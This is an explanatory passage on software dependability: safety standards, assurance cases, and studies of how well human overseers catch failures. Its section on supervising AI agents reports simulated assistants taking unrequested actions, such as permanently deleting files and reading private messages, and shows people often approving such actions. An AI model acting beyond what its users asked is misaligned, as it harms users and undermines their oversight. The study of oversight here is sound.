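A security flaw may do no harm until an attacker uses it, so repairing the flaw after release can still prevent a failure. A policy of releasing software and repairing it later can therefore protect users if developers find and fix the flaws before attackers exploit them.

Finding flaws faster helps only if the fixes keep up. Suppose a company uses AI tools to search widely used programs for flaws and keeps a public list of the results. After some months, the list shows 5,000 flaws, of which 200 (4%) are marked as fixed and the other 4,800 as reported to the software's maintainers.

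Such a figure would show that far more flaws had been found than recorded as fixed. It wouldn't show that the software had become worse, since the flaws were there before anyone found them, or that maintainers will leave the other 96% unfixed. Some reports may be recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws before anyone updated the list. The flaws may also differ in how much harm an attacker could do with them.

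Better detection can't close that gap by itself. If AI tools report 100 real flaws a week and maintainers fix 20, the backlog grows by 80 a week, and it would still grow by 60 if maintainers worked twice as fast. Maintainers can reduce the danger by fixing the worst flaws first, but they need time to work out which those are, and attackers can use similar tools to look for the same flaws.

When software faces attackers, a developer can't assume that a flaw will be fixed soon after it is found. An estimate of repair time has to include how long a report waits for a maintainer, how long the fix takes to write and test, and how long users take to install it. The longer these delays, the more likely an attacker is to exploit the flaw first, and the more valuable it is to prevent flaws before release.

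Any fix may introduce a new failure into software that people already use, and this is more likely when maintainers hurry to clear a backlog by skipping tests or staged releases. CrowdStrike's faulty file was an update to a product that companies had installed to protect their computers.

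## Whether "good enough" can be checked

A defender of formal correctness can object that fitness for purpose isn't a standard, because no result would count as failing it. After a faulty update, for example, a company can insist that its software was still good enough. If the software had a specification, customers could point to the line it violated, but without one they may have only their opinion against the company's.

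Safety engineers have worked on this problem for decades. They rate software on axes much like Shaw's and attach to each rating a set of checks that an outsider can confirm. A project can clearly fail under these schemes, but it is less clear that passing means its software is dependable.

### A table for military software

*MIL-STD-882E* is the US Department of Defense's system safety standard. The Department issued it in May 2012 and amended it in September 2023 as part of a plan to reduce harm to civilians. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in a presentation also titled *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a review had found 62 gaps in the standard and that the Department was considering whether to revise or replace it.

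Engineers who follow the standard start by rating how severe a failure could be. A catastrophic failure could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. A negligible one would cost less than $100,000 and injure nobody badly enough to miss a day's work. Critical and marginal failures fall between these.

For hardware, engineers combine severity with the probability of an accident. The standard rules this out as the sole method for software, because working out the chance that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best". Engineers also rate how much control the software has, which they can work out from the design:

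- Autonomous: the software controls dangerous equipment, and nothing can reliably step in to prevent an accident.
- Semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms have time to step in, or the software displays a warning that an operator must act on at once.
- Redundant fault tolerant: someone or something else must complete the software's command, and the system has several independent safeguards against each hazard.
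- Influential: operators use the software's information, but don't have to act on it to avoid an accident.
- No safety impact: the software neither controls anything dangerous nor supplies safety information.

The two ratings together give a criticality index from 1, the most critical, to 5:

| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
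| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigor, which is the set of checks the project must carry out. At index 1, the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software's safety in depth. At index 2 it may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 it may skip the design analysis as well. At index 4 it must do only some safety testing, and at index 5 it doesn't have to do any checks. Even index 1 doesn't require a formal proof.

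The table covers combinations that Kang and Shaw say little about, such as a program that recommends drug doses for a doctor to approve. A wrong dose could kill, so the severity is catastrophic. The doctor's approval alone wouldn't put the program in the third category, because that category also requires independent safeguards, such as a pump that blocks dangerous doses. The index is 2 with those safeguards and probably 1 without them.

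A team can visibly fail this test. If it skips the checks for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The program manager then has to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal acceptance of the risk, and a representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a high risk. The military standard thus specifies who decides and who must agree, while Shaw names nobody to check that developers have done their duty.

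### Counting on the driver

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains how engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 for no injuries to S3 for fatal ones. Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how often a car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, measures whether an average driver in suitable condition could avoid the harm, with C3 the hardest to control.

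Controllability is a form of human oversight, and the standard gives rough figures for it. In a C1 event, at least 99% of drivers or other road users can avoid harm. In a C2 event, at least 90% can, and in a C3 event, fewer than 90% can.

If any rating is zero, the event needs no automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Otherwise engineers can find the level by adding the three ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A. Events with lower totals need only the company's ordinary quality management. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, half need no ASIL and only one gets level D.

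Adding the ratings works much like multiplying probabilities. The share of people who can't avoid harm rises from 1% at the limit for C1 to 10% at the limit for C2. Each of the upper steps on the exposure scale also represents about ten times as much driving as the step below it. One more point on either scale therefore means roughly ten times the danger, much as a tenfold rise in missed failures did in the earlier formula for tolerable failure rates.

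The level then determines which methods ISO 26262 recommends or requires, as *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes. The standard recommends formal verification of code at levels C and D, but engineers can comply without it if they justify their other methods.

### Influence, and consequence alone

Medical regulators face a similar question when a company relies on a computer model. ASME V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018, covers models that support decisions about medical devices. Engineers rate the consequence of a wrong decision and the model's influence, which is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence. Suppose a company simulates whether a heart stent will crack. If it also bends real stents in a laboratory, the simulation has less influence, and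 the company can justify using it with weaker evidence that it is accurate.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed the same two factors in January 2025, in draft guidance on using AI to support decisions about drugs. In one of its examples, a drug could cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model predicts which trial participants are at low risk and can go home after a dose. If the model alone decides, its influence is high, and so is the danger if it sends the wrong person home. The company would then need strong evidence that the model works. Even final FDA guidance only recommends methods, so a company may propose another way to meet the law.

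Model influence resembles Shaw's second axis, except that the safeguard is other evidence rather than a person watching. A company can examine its laboratory results before it decides, which is easier than predicting how alert an overseer will be next year.

The civil aviation standard DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, grades software solely by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level E is for software whose failure would not affect safety. A team must meet 71 objectives at Level A, 26 at Level D and none at Level E.

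Pilots still affect the grade, because safety engineers consider them when judging how serious a failure would be. If an autopilot disconnects in calm weather at high altitude, the pilots can easily take over, but if it pushes the nose down seconds before an automatic landing in fog, they may have no time to react. Because the grade combines the effects of a failure with the pilots' ability to respond, a low letter grade alone doesn't show whether the failure would be harmless in itself or only while a pilot is paying attention. Engineers need to know which is true if airlines later change what pilots do.

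### One brake under two schemes

The choice of scheme can matter a lot for an automatic emergency brake. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a rule the US road safety agency proposed in 2023, describes a system that detects an imminent crash. It brakes if the driver hasn't, or brakes harder if the driver hasn't braked enough.

The system can fail by braking hard when the road is clear, or by not braking when a crash is imminent. The ratings below are illustrations, and a carmaker would need data to support them.

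| Failure | ISO 26262 | MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes hard on a clear motorway | S3 + E4 + C3 = 10, level D | Catastrophic, autonomous: index 1 |
| Doesn't brake before a crash | S3 + E1 + C3 = 7, level A | Catastrophic, semi-autonomous: index 1 |

The schemes agree on the first failure. Motorway driving is common, a car behind may hit the braking car, and someone could die. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) likewise lists some kinds of unwanted braking as examples of level D and others as level C.

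ISO 26262 and the military table rate the second failure differently. A driver is rarely about to hit the car ahead, so ISO 26262 gives the failure a low exposure rating and the lowest of its four safety levels (ASILs). If at least 90% of drivers could still brake in time, the total falls to 6 and the failure gets no ASIL. The military table does not account for how rare the situation is. Someone could die and the software operates the brakes, so the index is 1 whether or not the driver has time to step in.

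There is a good argument for the ISO rating, since a car whose emergency brake fails to act is no more dangerous than a car without one, as long as the driver hasn't come to rely on it. But people buy the system for the rare moments when it needs to act. A carmaker could therefore meet the highest standard for avoiding unwanted braking while meeting only a low standard for braking when needed, which is the system's purpose.

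*Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) describes the same problem with emergency manoeuvres. Engineers design these manoeuvres for rare events, and some of those events get level A or no level because their exposure is low. The paper concludes that engineers can't use the levels to determine the safety goals for such systems.

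Engineers can also change a rating by redescribing the situation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that if a rating seems too cautious, engineers can add detail to the scenario, which may lower its exposure. "Driving on a motorway" might be E4, but "driving on a wet motorway with a lorry close behind" might be E2. That would reduce level D to level B, even though the car and software are the same. To prevent this, an auditor should ask for the combined exposure of all the scenarios in which the failure would be dangerous.

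Ratings also have to change as drivers do less. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* points out that drivers will be less available to control failures as automation increases, which will move some systems to higher levels. A car with no driver must brake for every obstacle, including those a driver would have dealt with long before a crash was imminent, so failing to brake would probably be a level D failure. Shaw worries about this creeping automation, but here the standard requires engineers to reconsider the rating when they change the system.

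These schemes answer part of the objection, because once people agree on a rating, an outsider can check whether the team did the work it requires. But the rating depends on judgment, and two competent engineers may disagree about it.

### From following practices to making claims

Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, makes a more basic criticism in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009), where he calls the usual approach indirect. Developers follow practices thought to produce dependable software, then cite those practices as evidence that their software is dependable. But nobody has shown that any practice works reliably enough to serve as that evidence. A team can analyse its requirements, review its code and complete every test on the list, and still build a machine that gives patients fatal overdoses.

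He wants developers to begin by stating which properties matter and how much confidence each one needs. A radiotherapy machine may sometimes be unavailable, but it must not overdose a patient. A file-synchronization program may report conflicts that don't exist, but it must never silently replace a newer file with an older one. Developers then have to produce direct evidence that the system has the properties they stated.

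Daniel Jackson, like his father Michael, wants claims about the world, such as "no patient receives an excessive dose", instead of about code, such as "the beam settings are computed correctly". He thinks that if the requirement behind the Warsaw accident had referred to the plane being on the ground instead of its wheels turning, someone might have questioned whether the two always happen together.

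The National Research Council's 2007 report takes the same position, but it isn't independent support, because Daniel Jackson chaired the committee and based his article on its work. The report adds that unless a supplier makes explicit claims, nobody can clearly determine what would count as a failure, so nobody can hold the supplier to account. The committee accepts the objection that "good enough" can be meaningless, and its remedy is to make suppliers say what they mean by it.

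### How an assurance case works

Developers can present their claims and evidence in an assurance case, which Daniel Jackson calls a dependability case. It is a written argument that breaks a claim about a system into smaller claims, until evidence can support each one directly. A carmaker might claim that its emergency brake will brake hard on a clear road less than once in 100,000 hours of driving. The argument could have four parts:

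- The software brakes hard only if the radar and the camera both report an obstacle. The evidence is a proof about the code.
- The radar and the camera seldom both report an obstacle that isn't there. The evidence is recordings from test drives.
- No other component can apply the brakes through this system. The evidence is a review of the design.
- Garages will realign the camera whenever they replace a windscreen. This is an assumption, and the case must name who is responsible for it.

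A formal proof supports only the first part. For the second, suppose that in test drives each sensor reported a false obstacle in one hour out of 1,000. If the sensors fail independently, both will report one in the same hour about once in a million hours, which easily supports the claim. But low sun on a metal bridge might fool both. If a tenth of the radar's false reports occur in conditions that also fool the camera, both will report a false obstacle about once in 10,000 hours. That is ten times as often as the claim allows, even if every step of the development followed the standard.

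Daniel Jackson sets three conditions for such a case. It must be auditable, so that an independent expert can evaluate it without already knowing the system. It must be complete, with every unproved assumption stated. And it must be sound, which rules out assuming without evidence that two sensors fail independently.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask developers to look for reasons their own argument might be wrong. They call these reasons defeaters, and the metal bridge is one. Developers record each defeater and how they dealt with it. Confidence in the case should depend on how many serious defeaters they considered and eliminated or reduced.

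It also helps to decide in advance what evidence would be enough. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* describes an analysis of part of an aircraft wing. The engineer set the criteria before running it, and the calculated stresses looked acceptable. But engineers calculate stress by dividing a part into small pieces, and they need to show that smaller pieces wouldn't change the answer much. The evidence for this fell short of the criteria, so the engineer didn't record a pass and referred the question to human judgment. A developer who set the criteria afterwards could easily have accepted the favourable numbers.

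Assurance cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers behind the fire. Many of the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. Those dangers involved fuel and hot pipes, not software, but developers who already trust their product could make the same mistake. Searching for defeaters is meant to counter this habit, although people who are sure a product is safe may not search thoroughly.

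### The cost of an audit

A defender of standards can reply that prescribed practices are easier to audit. An auditor can take each objective in DO-178C and ask for the record that shows the team met it. An auditor of the brake's assurance case has to understand radar, cameras and statistics, and think of situations like the metal bridge. Two auditors may also reach different conclusions about the same argument.

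Some evidence supports this reply. The National Research Council reports that DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, was vague enough for different evaluators to reach very different results. In a survey it cites, 76% of respondents acknowledged inconsistency between approving authorities. Regulators then issued more prescriptive guidance and trained the evaluators, whose decisions became more uniform. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) likewise says that the military standard gives too little detail about which measures suit which risk, and proposes using ISO 26262 to help fill the gap.

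Daniel Jackson expects an assurance case, like a formal proof, to be hard to construct but easy to check. A computer can check the parts that are proofs, but the other parts are harder to check. For example, no program can decide whether a carmaker's test drives were enough like ordinary driving, and an auditor who wants to be sure may have to repeat much of the carmaker's thinking.

A cheap audit is worth little if it examines the wrong thing. The Council says that evaluators for the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying software security, mostly read documents that a contractor has prepared for them. A product can therefore pass even if the evaluators don't understand in depth how it works. They also concentrate on security features, such as passwords and access controls. The Council compares this to judging a building's security by its door locks, when burglars look for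 an unguarded way in.

Developers can combine approaches. A standard can set minimum practices that any trained auditor can confirm, and regulators can demand an assurance case for the few properties whose failure could kill someone. This would limit expensive auditing to the claims where a mistake matters most.

### Whether stricter levels reduce failures

If stricter levels made software fail less often, the practices they require would be good evidence. The data on this are limited, and some suggest the extra work achieves little.

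The most direct comparison is a 2001 study by Andy German and Gavin Mooney, which the National Research Council describes. They compared aircraft software that had met Level A of DO-178B with software that had met Level B, and found no discernible difference in the remaining anomalies, which included many serious defects that affected safety.

The main extra requirement at Level A is a measure of testing called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose a program brakes only if the radar reports an obstacle, the camera reports one, and the driver isn't accelerating hard. Level B requires at least one test in which the program brakes and one in which it doesn't. Level A requires tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough, one with all three conditions true and one for each condition with only that condition false.

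Such tests can expose a condition that the programmers wrote incorrectly, but they are a poor way to find one that the programmers left out, since the measure counts only what is in the code. In a survey that the Council cites, 59% of respondents said this kind of testing rarely revealed errors and 12% said it never did, while 75% found its cost and time substantial or nearly prohibitive.

The study compared only the top two levels, and Level B is already demanding, so it doesn't show that the whole system of levels is useless. The Level A programs may also have been harder to write, in which case the extra testing might have reduced their defects to the same number as in the easier ones.

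Windows 2000 had many security vulnerabilities even though it was certified at the fourth of the Common Criteria's seven levels, the highest that ordinary commercial products usually seek. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, was already more secure before it was certified. The Council also cites a comparison of database products in which one with several certifications had a higher rate of vulnerabilities than one with none. These examples are evidence against relying on certificates, but they cover few products. The explanation for the Windows improvement comes from Microsoft itself, and a member of the committee took part in that work at the company.

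The best evidence on the other side comes from civil aviation, where software has played a part in few serious accidents and many engineers credit DO-178B. The Council suggests that the standard may work through its effect on developers, who may become more careful and more willing to accept criticism when they know that lives depend on their code and have to justify every step. One engineer at a large computer company told the committee that once managers had to spend money on safety, they became more open to better practices in general. If this explanation is right, a rule could reduce failures even if the tests it required found nothing.

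But aviation also has experienced manufacturers, powerful customers and thorough accident investigations, so nobody can tell how much of its record is due to the standard. A fair comparison would require a lot of data. Suppose software at one level fails seriously once in a million hours, and a stricter level halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would have to follow each kind for about 50 million hours and record about 75 serious failures in total. If the software failed only once in a billion hours, they would need 50 billion hours of each.

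Researchers could instead study smaller faults, which are much more common, but few developers publish them. Daniel Jackson wrote that the software industry had nothing comparable to the road safety records kept by US agencies. Those records cover every fatal accident, about 40,000 a year when he wrote, and how particular vehicle models perform in crashes. Researchers can use them to find out which design features save lives.

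### A field guide to assurance techniques

In her 2026 keynote, Shaw argues that software engineers also lack consistent descriptions of the techniques they might choose from. She proposes a "field guide", an open-ended catalogue of ways to gain confidence in software. Each entry would describe the properties a technique can check, the information and skill it requires, its cost, how well it works on large programs, how much it covers, how much confidence it gives, and the stage of development it suits. The catalogue would include techniques for evaluating AI alongside proofs and tests.

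A developer would start with the properties and required confidence from the system's credential. The field guide would then help them work out how much confidence the available money can buy and how much the required confidence will cost. Shaw presents the guide as a challenge to other researchers, and leaves open how they should build it and how developers should choose a combination of techniques.

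Her headings are a sensible start, but some would be hard to fill in. Confidence is the hardest, because different techniques support different kinds of claim. A proof can show that a property always holds under stated assumptions, a series of tests can put an upper bound on how often a program fails, and an expert can judge that a screen is easy to read. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* treats such guarantees as different in kind, with no common scale. A guide that rated the three techniques 9, 7 and 5 out of 10 would hide what developers most need to know. Each entry should state exactly what a successful result allows them to claim.

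The entries would also need measurements. Researchers could plant known faults in a range of programs, or collect faults that had already caused trouble, and record how many of each kind a technique finds and how many hours of work it takes. They would have to report which programs they used, since a technique that works well on a compiler may do little for a hospital database. Yang and colleagues' compiler study is a good model because they ran the same tests on a proved compiler and on ordinary ones.

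Shaw wants developers to combine techniques, so the guide would have to show how much the faults found by each technique overlap. Suppose a program has 100 faults, of which code review finds 80 and testing finds 60. Together they might find all 100, or only 80 if testing finds nothing that review misses. The separate success rates are the same in both cases, so researchers would need to publish which faults each technique found.

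Finally, someone would have to check whether past claims were true. If developers make 100 claims with 95% confidence, about 95 should prove true in use. If only 70 do, the developers are overconfident or their techniques give overconfident estimates, and later users of the guide should reduce their confidence to match. This would give "good enough" the kind of test its critics ask for, but it depends on companies reporting their failures. The National Research Council wanted accident reports to include the software itself where possible, so that other experts could examine the same evidence, but it did not propose forcing companies to reveal their secrets.

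Even a well-funded guide couldn't confirm such claims for software that should fail only once in a billion hours. Its entries could record how often a technique misses particular kinds of fault, but engineers would still have to infer the software's failure rate from those results, because nobody can observe it directly.

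## Whether human overseers catch failures

Experiments since the 1990s suggest that human overseers often catch far fewer failures than engineers expect. This matters when nobody can observe a failure rate directly and engineers rely on a person watching instead. ISO 26262 lets carmakers do less checking if most drivers could avoid the harm, and Shaw's oversight axis works in a similar way. Such allowances are safe only if people catch about as many failures as engineers expect.

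### Four steps to stop a failure

To stop a failure, an overseer has to complete four steps:

- See it: signs of the failure must be visible, and the person must be looking at them.
- Recognise it: the person must realise that something is wrong.
- Be able to act: the person needs authority, working controls and enough time.
- Act correctly: the response must prevent the harm.

Suppose a nurse oversees a pump that sometimes sets the wrong dose. She looks at the display in time for 90% of the wrong doses and recognises 80% of those as wrong. She can reach the pump before it does harm in 95% of the cases she recognises, and she then sets the right dose 98% of the time. She therefore stops about 67% of the failures (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.98). If the hospital made the last two steps perfect, she would still stop only 72%, because most of her misses come from not looking in time or not recognising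 the error.

A small drop in the share of failures that overseers catch can greatly increase the number that get through. If software fails 1,000 times a year, an overseer who catches 90% of the failures misses 100, and one who catches 50% misses 500. A drop from 99% to 95% also multiplies the missed failures by five, from 10 to 50.

### Relying on an automated aid

Automation bias is people's tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment that she and her colleagues published in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer, following a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses.

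The flights included 100 events that needed a response. The aid gave no alert for six of them and recommended the wrong response for another six. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, even though the correct information was on their screens. Only one student followed none of them. The students underestimated how often the aid announced events, guessing about 81% when the figure was 94%.

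The aid still raised the students' overall score from about 84 correct responses to 89. Going by Skitka's averages, it led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. The aid was therefore worth using if every event mattered equally, but the students would have been better off without it if a mistake on one of those 12 events did twice as much harm as a mistake elsewhere.

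Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpits. The result came from students on a simplified simulator, but pilots in a separate study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers made the same kinds of error. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though this may only mean that careful pilots feel more accountable. When pilots described their decisions afterwards, they also tended to "remember" signs they expected to have seen but that hadn't been there. An organisation that asks its overseers how well they are checking may therefore get honest but wrong answers.

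Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation didn't announce, and to follow its wrong instructions. If two people each missed 40% of failures independently, both would miss only 16%, but adding a second overseer brought no such improvement in these crews. Training people about automation bias made them follow fewer wrong instructions but didn't reduce the number of events they missed.

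### Rare failures are harder to spot

Good software fails much less often than Skitka's aid, which makes it harder to oversee. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search artificial images of baggage for target objects. When the researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that the volunteers missed quadrupled. One likely reason is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. Some also get so used to answering "nothing there" that they respond too quickly.

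Trained people have the same difficulty. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though these rates are not typical.

People can miss a much larger share of targets when the targets are extremely rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

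Suppose people who review a program's output do about as well as these players. If the program fails once in 100 uses and they catch 92% of the failures, 8 failures in every 10,000 uses get through. If developers then improve the program until it fails only once in 1,000 uses, but the reviewers catch just 27% of those failures, about 7 in every 10,000 uses still get through, so worse oversight has cancelled nearly all of the improvement. Real reviewers' figures will differ, but a detection rate that developers measured when failures were common may not hold after the software gets better.

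### Wrong advice from a machine

When software gives advice, an overseer has to recognise which advice is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image appeared beside a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

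| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the advice was wrong. The published figures don't show how well the radiologists would have rated those 12 images without advice. Those images may have been harder, which would explain some of the drop. A wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer, either. Even so, a hospital that assumed its radiologists would correct 90% of the AI's mistakes would have been far too optimistic.

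An AI's explanation of its advice might help, since a bad explanation could reveal a bad answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation.

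Explanations didn't improve accuracy overall. On the beer reviews and exam questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's preferred answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, because the explanation made them more willing to agree with it either way. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.

The experiment also gives good evidence for human oversight. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. People with the AI's help also did better than either alone on the other two tasks. People and the AI made somewhat different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's.

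### Results that look right

Many overseers have no second source to check a result against, so they judge whether it looks plausible. Frieda checks her budget spreadsheet this way. Each year she has to rediscover the changes she made last time and work out what the company has changed since.

Suppose her department spends about $400,000 a year. If a formula counts every project twice, the total will be about $800,000 and she will notice at once. If a formula leaves out one $3,000 project, the total will be $397,000, which looks just as reasonable as the right answer. Checking by eye catches errors larger than the checker's own uncertainty and misses most of the smaller ones. Such a check may be good enough for planning next year's budget, but not for deciding whether the department can afford one more $3,000 project.

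Chemists had a similar problem with the Willoughby-Hoye scripts, which gave different results on different operating systems. The scripts helped them identify molecules by predicting measurements that they could compare with real ones. An error of nearly 1% didn't make the scripts crash or print anything absurd, so a chemist who looked over the output had little reason to doubt it. The error put studies in doubt, though not all of them necessarily reached wrong conclusions.

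Running the same data on two operating systems would have exposed the error even if the chemists didn't know the right answer, because the results should have been identical. Shaw notes that when scientists check their results by eye, they usually leave no record and have no check they can run again. If the users of these scripts had kept one dataset with a known answer and rerun it after every system update, they could have found the problem as soon as they changed computers.

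### Supervising AI agents

Many AI agents ask for permission before taking actions such as sending emails or running commands. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well this works with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. It attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

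One group of 34 participants had to allow or deny every action the assistant proposed, and they blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions. Twelve let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages. Thirty let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions.

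Another group of 35 set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. Overall, they blocked only 40% of unrequested actions. Participants felt highly in control whichever system they used, so a feeling of control is poor evidence of good oversight. However, they had no real money or messages at stake, and might have been more careful if they had.

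Professional developers often review an agent's code more carefully than its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so even an excellent code review may miss the damage.

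Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved agents' actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This suggests that awareness alone isn't much protection, though it doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless. Those who use agents most may both hear about more incidents and have more requests to approve.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny depends on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn that someone who keeps approving requests may be tired, so an agent shouldn't treat past approvals as a lasting preference. They also cite an eye-tracking experiment in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall.

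AI can help people review code, but it may direct their attention to the wrong things. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. They found more minor problems, but they didn't find any additional serious ones or save time.

The two surveys rely mainly on what developers say about their own habits, and neither measures the share of faults that reviewers catch. So a team that wants to run fewer other checks on AI-written code because a person will review it has to measure that share itself.

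### The test car in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. A safety operator sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and didn't predict her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a crash was imminent, but waited one second before responding. Uber had programmed this delay to stop the car braking for false alarms. The car sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left, enough time to travel about 11 feet at its speed of about 39 miles an hour.

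The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the crash. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. By the time the alert sounded, even a perfect response would have come too late.

The Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber. The company had kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking turned off during automated driving, and it relied on the operator to brake in emergencies that its own software wouldn't handle. Months earlier it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had recordings of its operators but seldom checked them, so it had little idea how closely they were watching the road.

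The car had a trained person at the wheel, so someone could have placed it well towards the safe end of the oversight axis on Shaw's figure. But Uber had asked her to watch for hours for something that rarely happened, and the experiments on rare targets suggest people do this badly.

### When oversight works

Human oversight has also saved many lives. In October 2008, a Qantas airliner flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched nose-down on its own because its flight control software mishandled false data from a faulty unit. The dives injured more than 100 of the 315 people on board, but the pilots regained control both times and diverted to Learmonth, and everyone survived.

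The pilots couldn't have missed the failure, because the aircraft dived. They had training and working controls, and cruising at 37,000 feet gave them time to recover. People were thrown against the ceiling before anyone could react, but without the pilots the failure might have killed everyone on board.

Designers can create some of these conditions. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents whose actions are limited, visible or easy to undo. Being able to undo an action gives the overseer more time. If an agent moves files to a recycle bin for 30 days instead of deleting them, a developer who misses the request can still recover the files a week later.

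Limits help because they don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. In Yan's experiment, every unrequested action that fell under a "never" rule failed, however distracted the participant was. People can therefore rule out the worst actions in advance and save their attention for requests that need judgment.

Overseers also do better if they encounter failures more often. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary screens contained a T. When the researchers added 50 screens with a T and showed the students where it was after each answer, the students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, with hardly any extra false alarms. Many countries require airports to use a similar system, which adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and immediately tells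 screeners when they have spotted one.

The added targets have to resemble the real ones. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved mainly at finding whichever letter the researchers had added more often. This is a serious limitation for software, because developers can plant only the kinds of failure they know about.

Becker and colleagues report that two other remedies didn't solve the problem: making people wait before they answered, and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Even planting targets isn't always the best choice. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, it led to no more detections than having two people screen each image.

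### Testing the overseers

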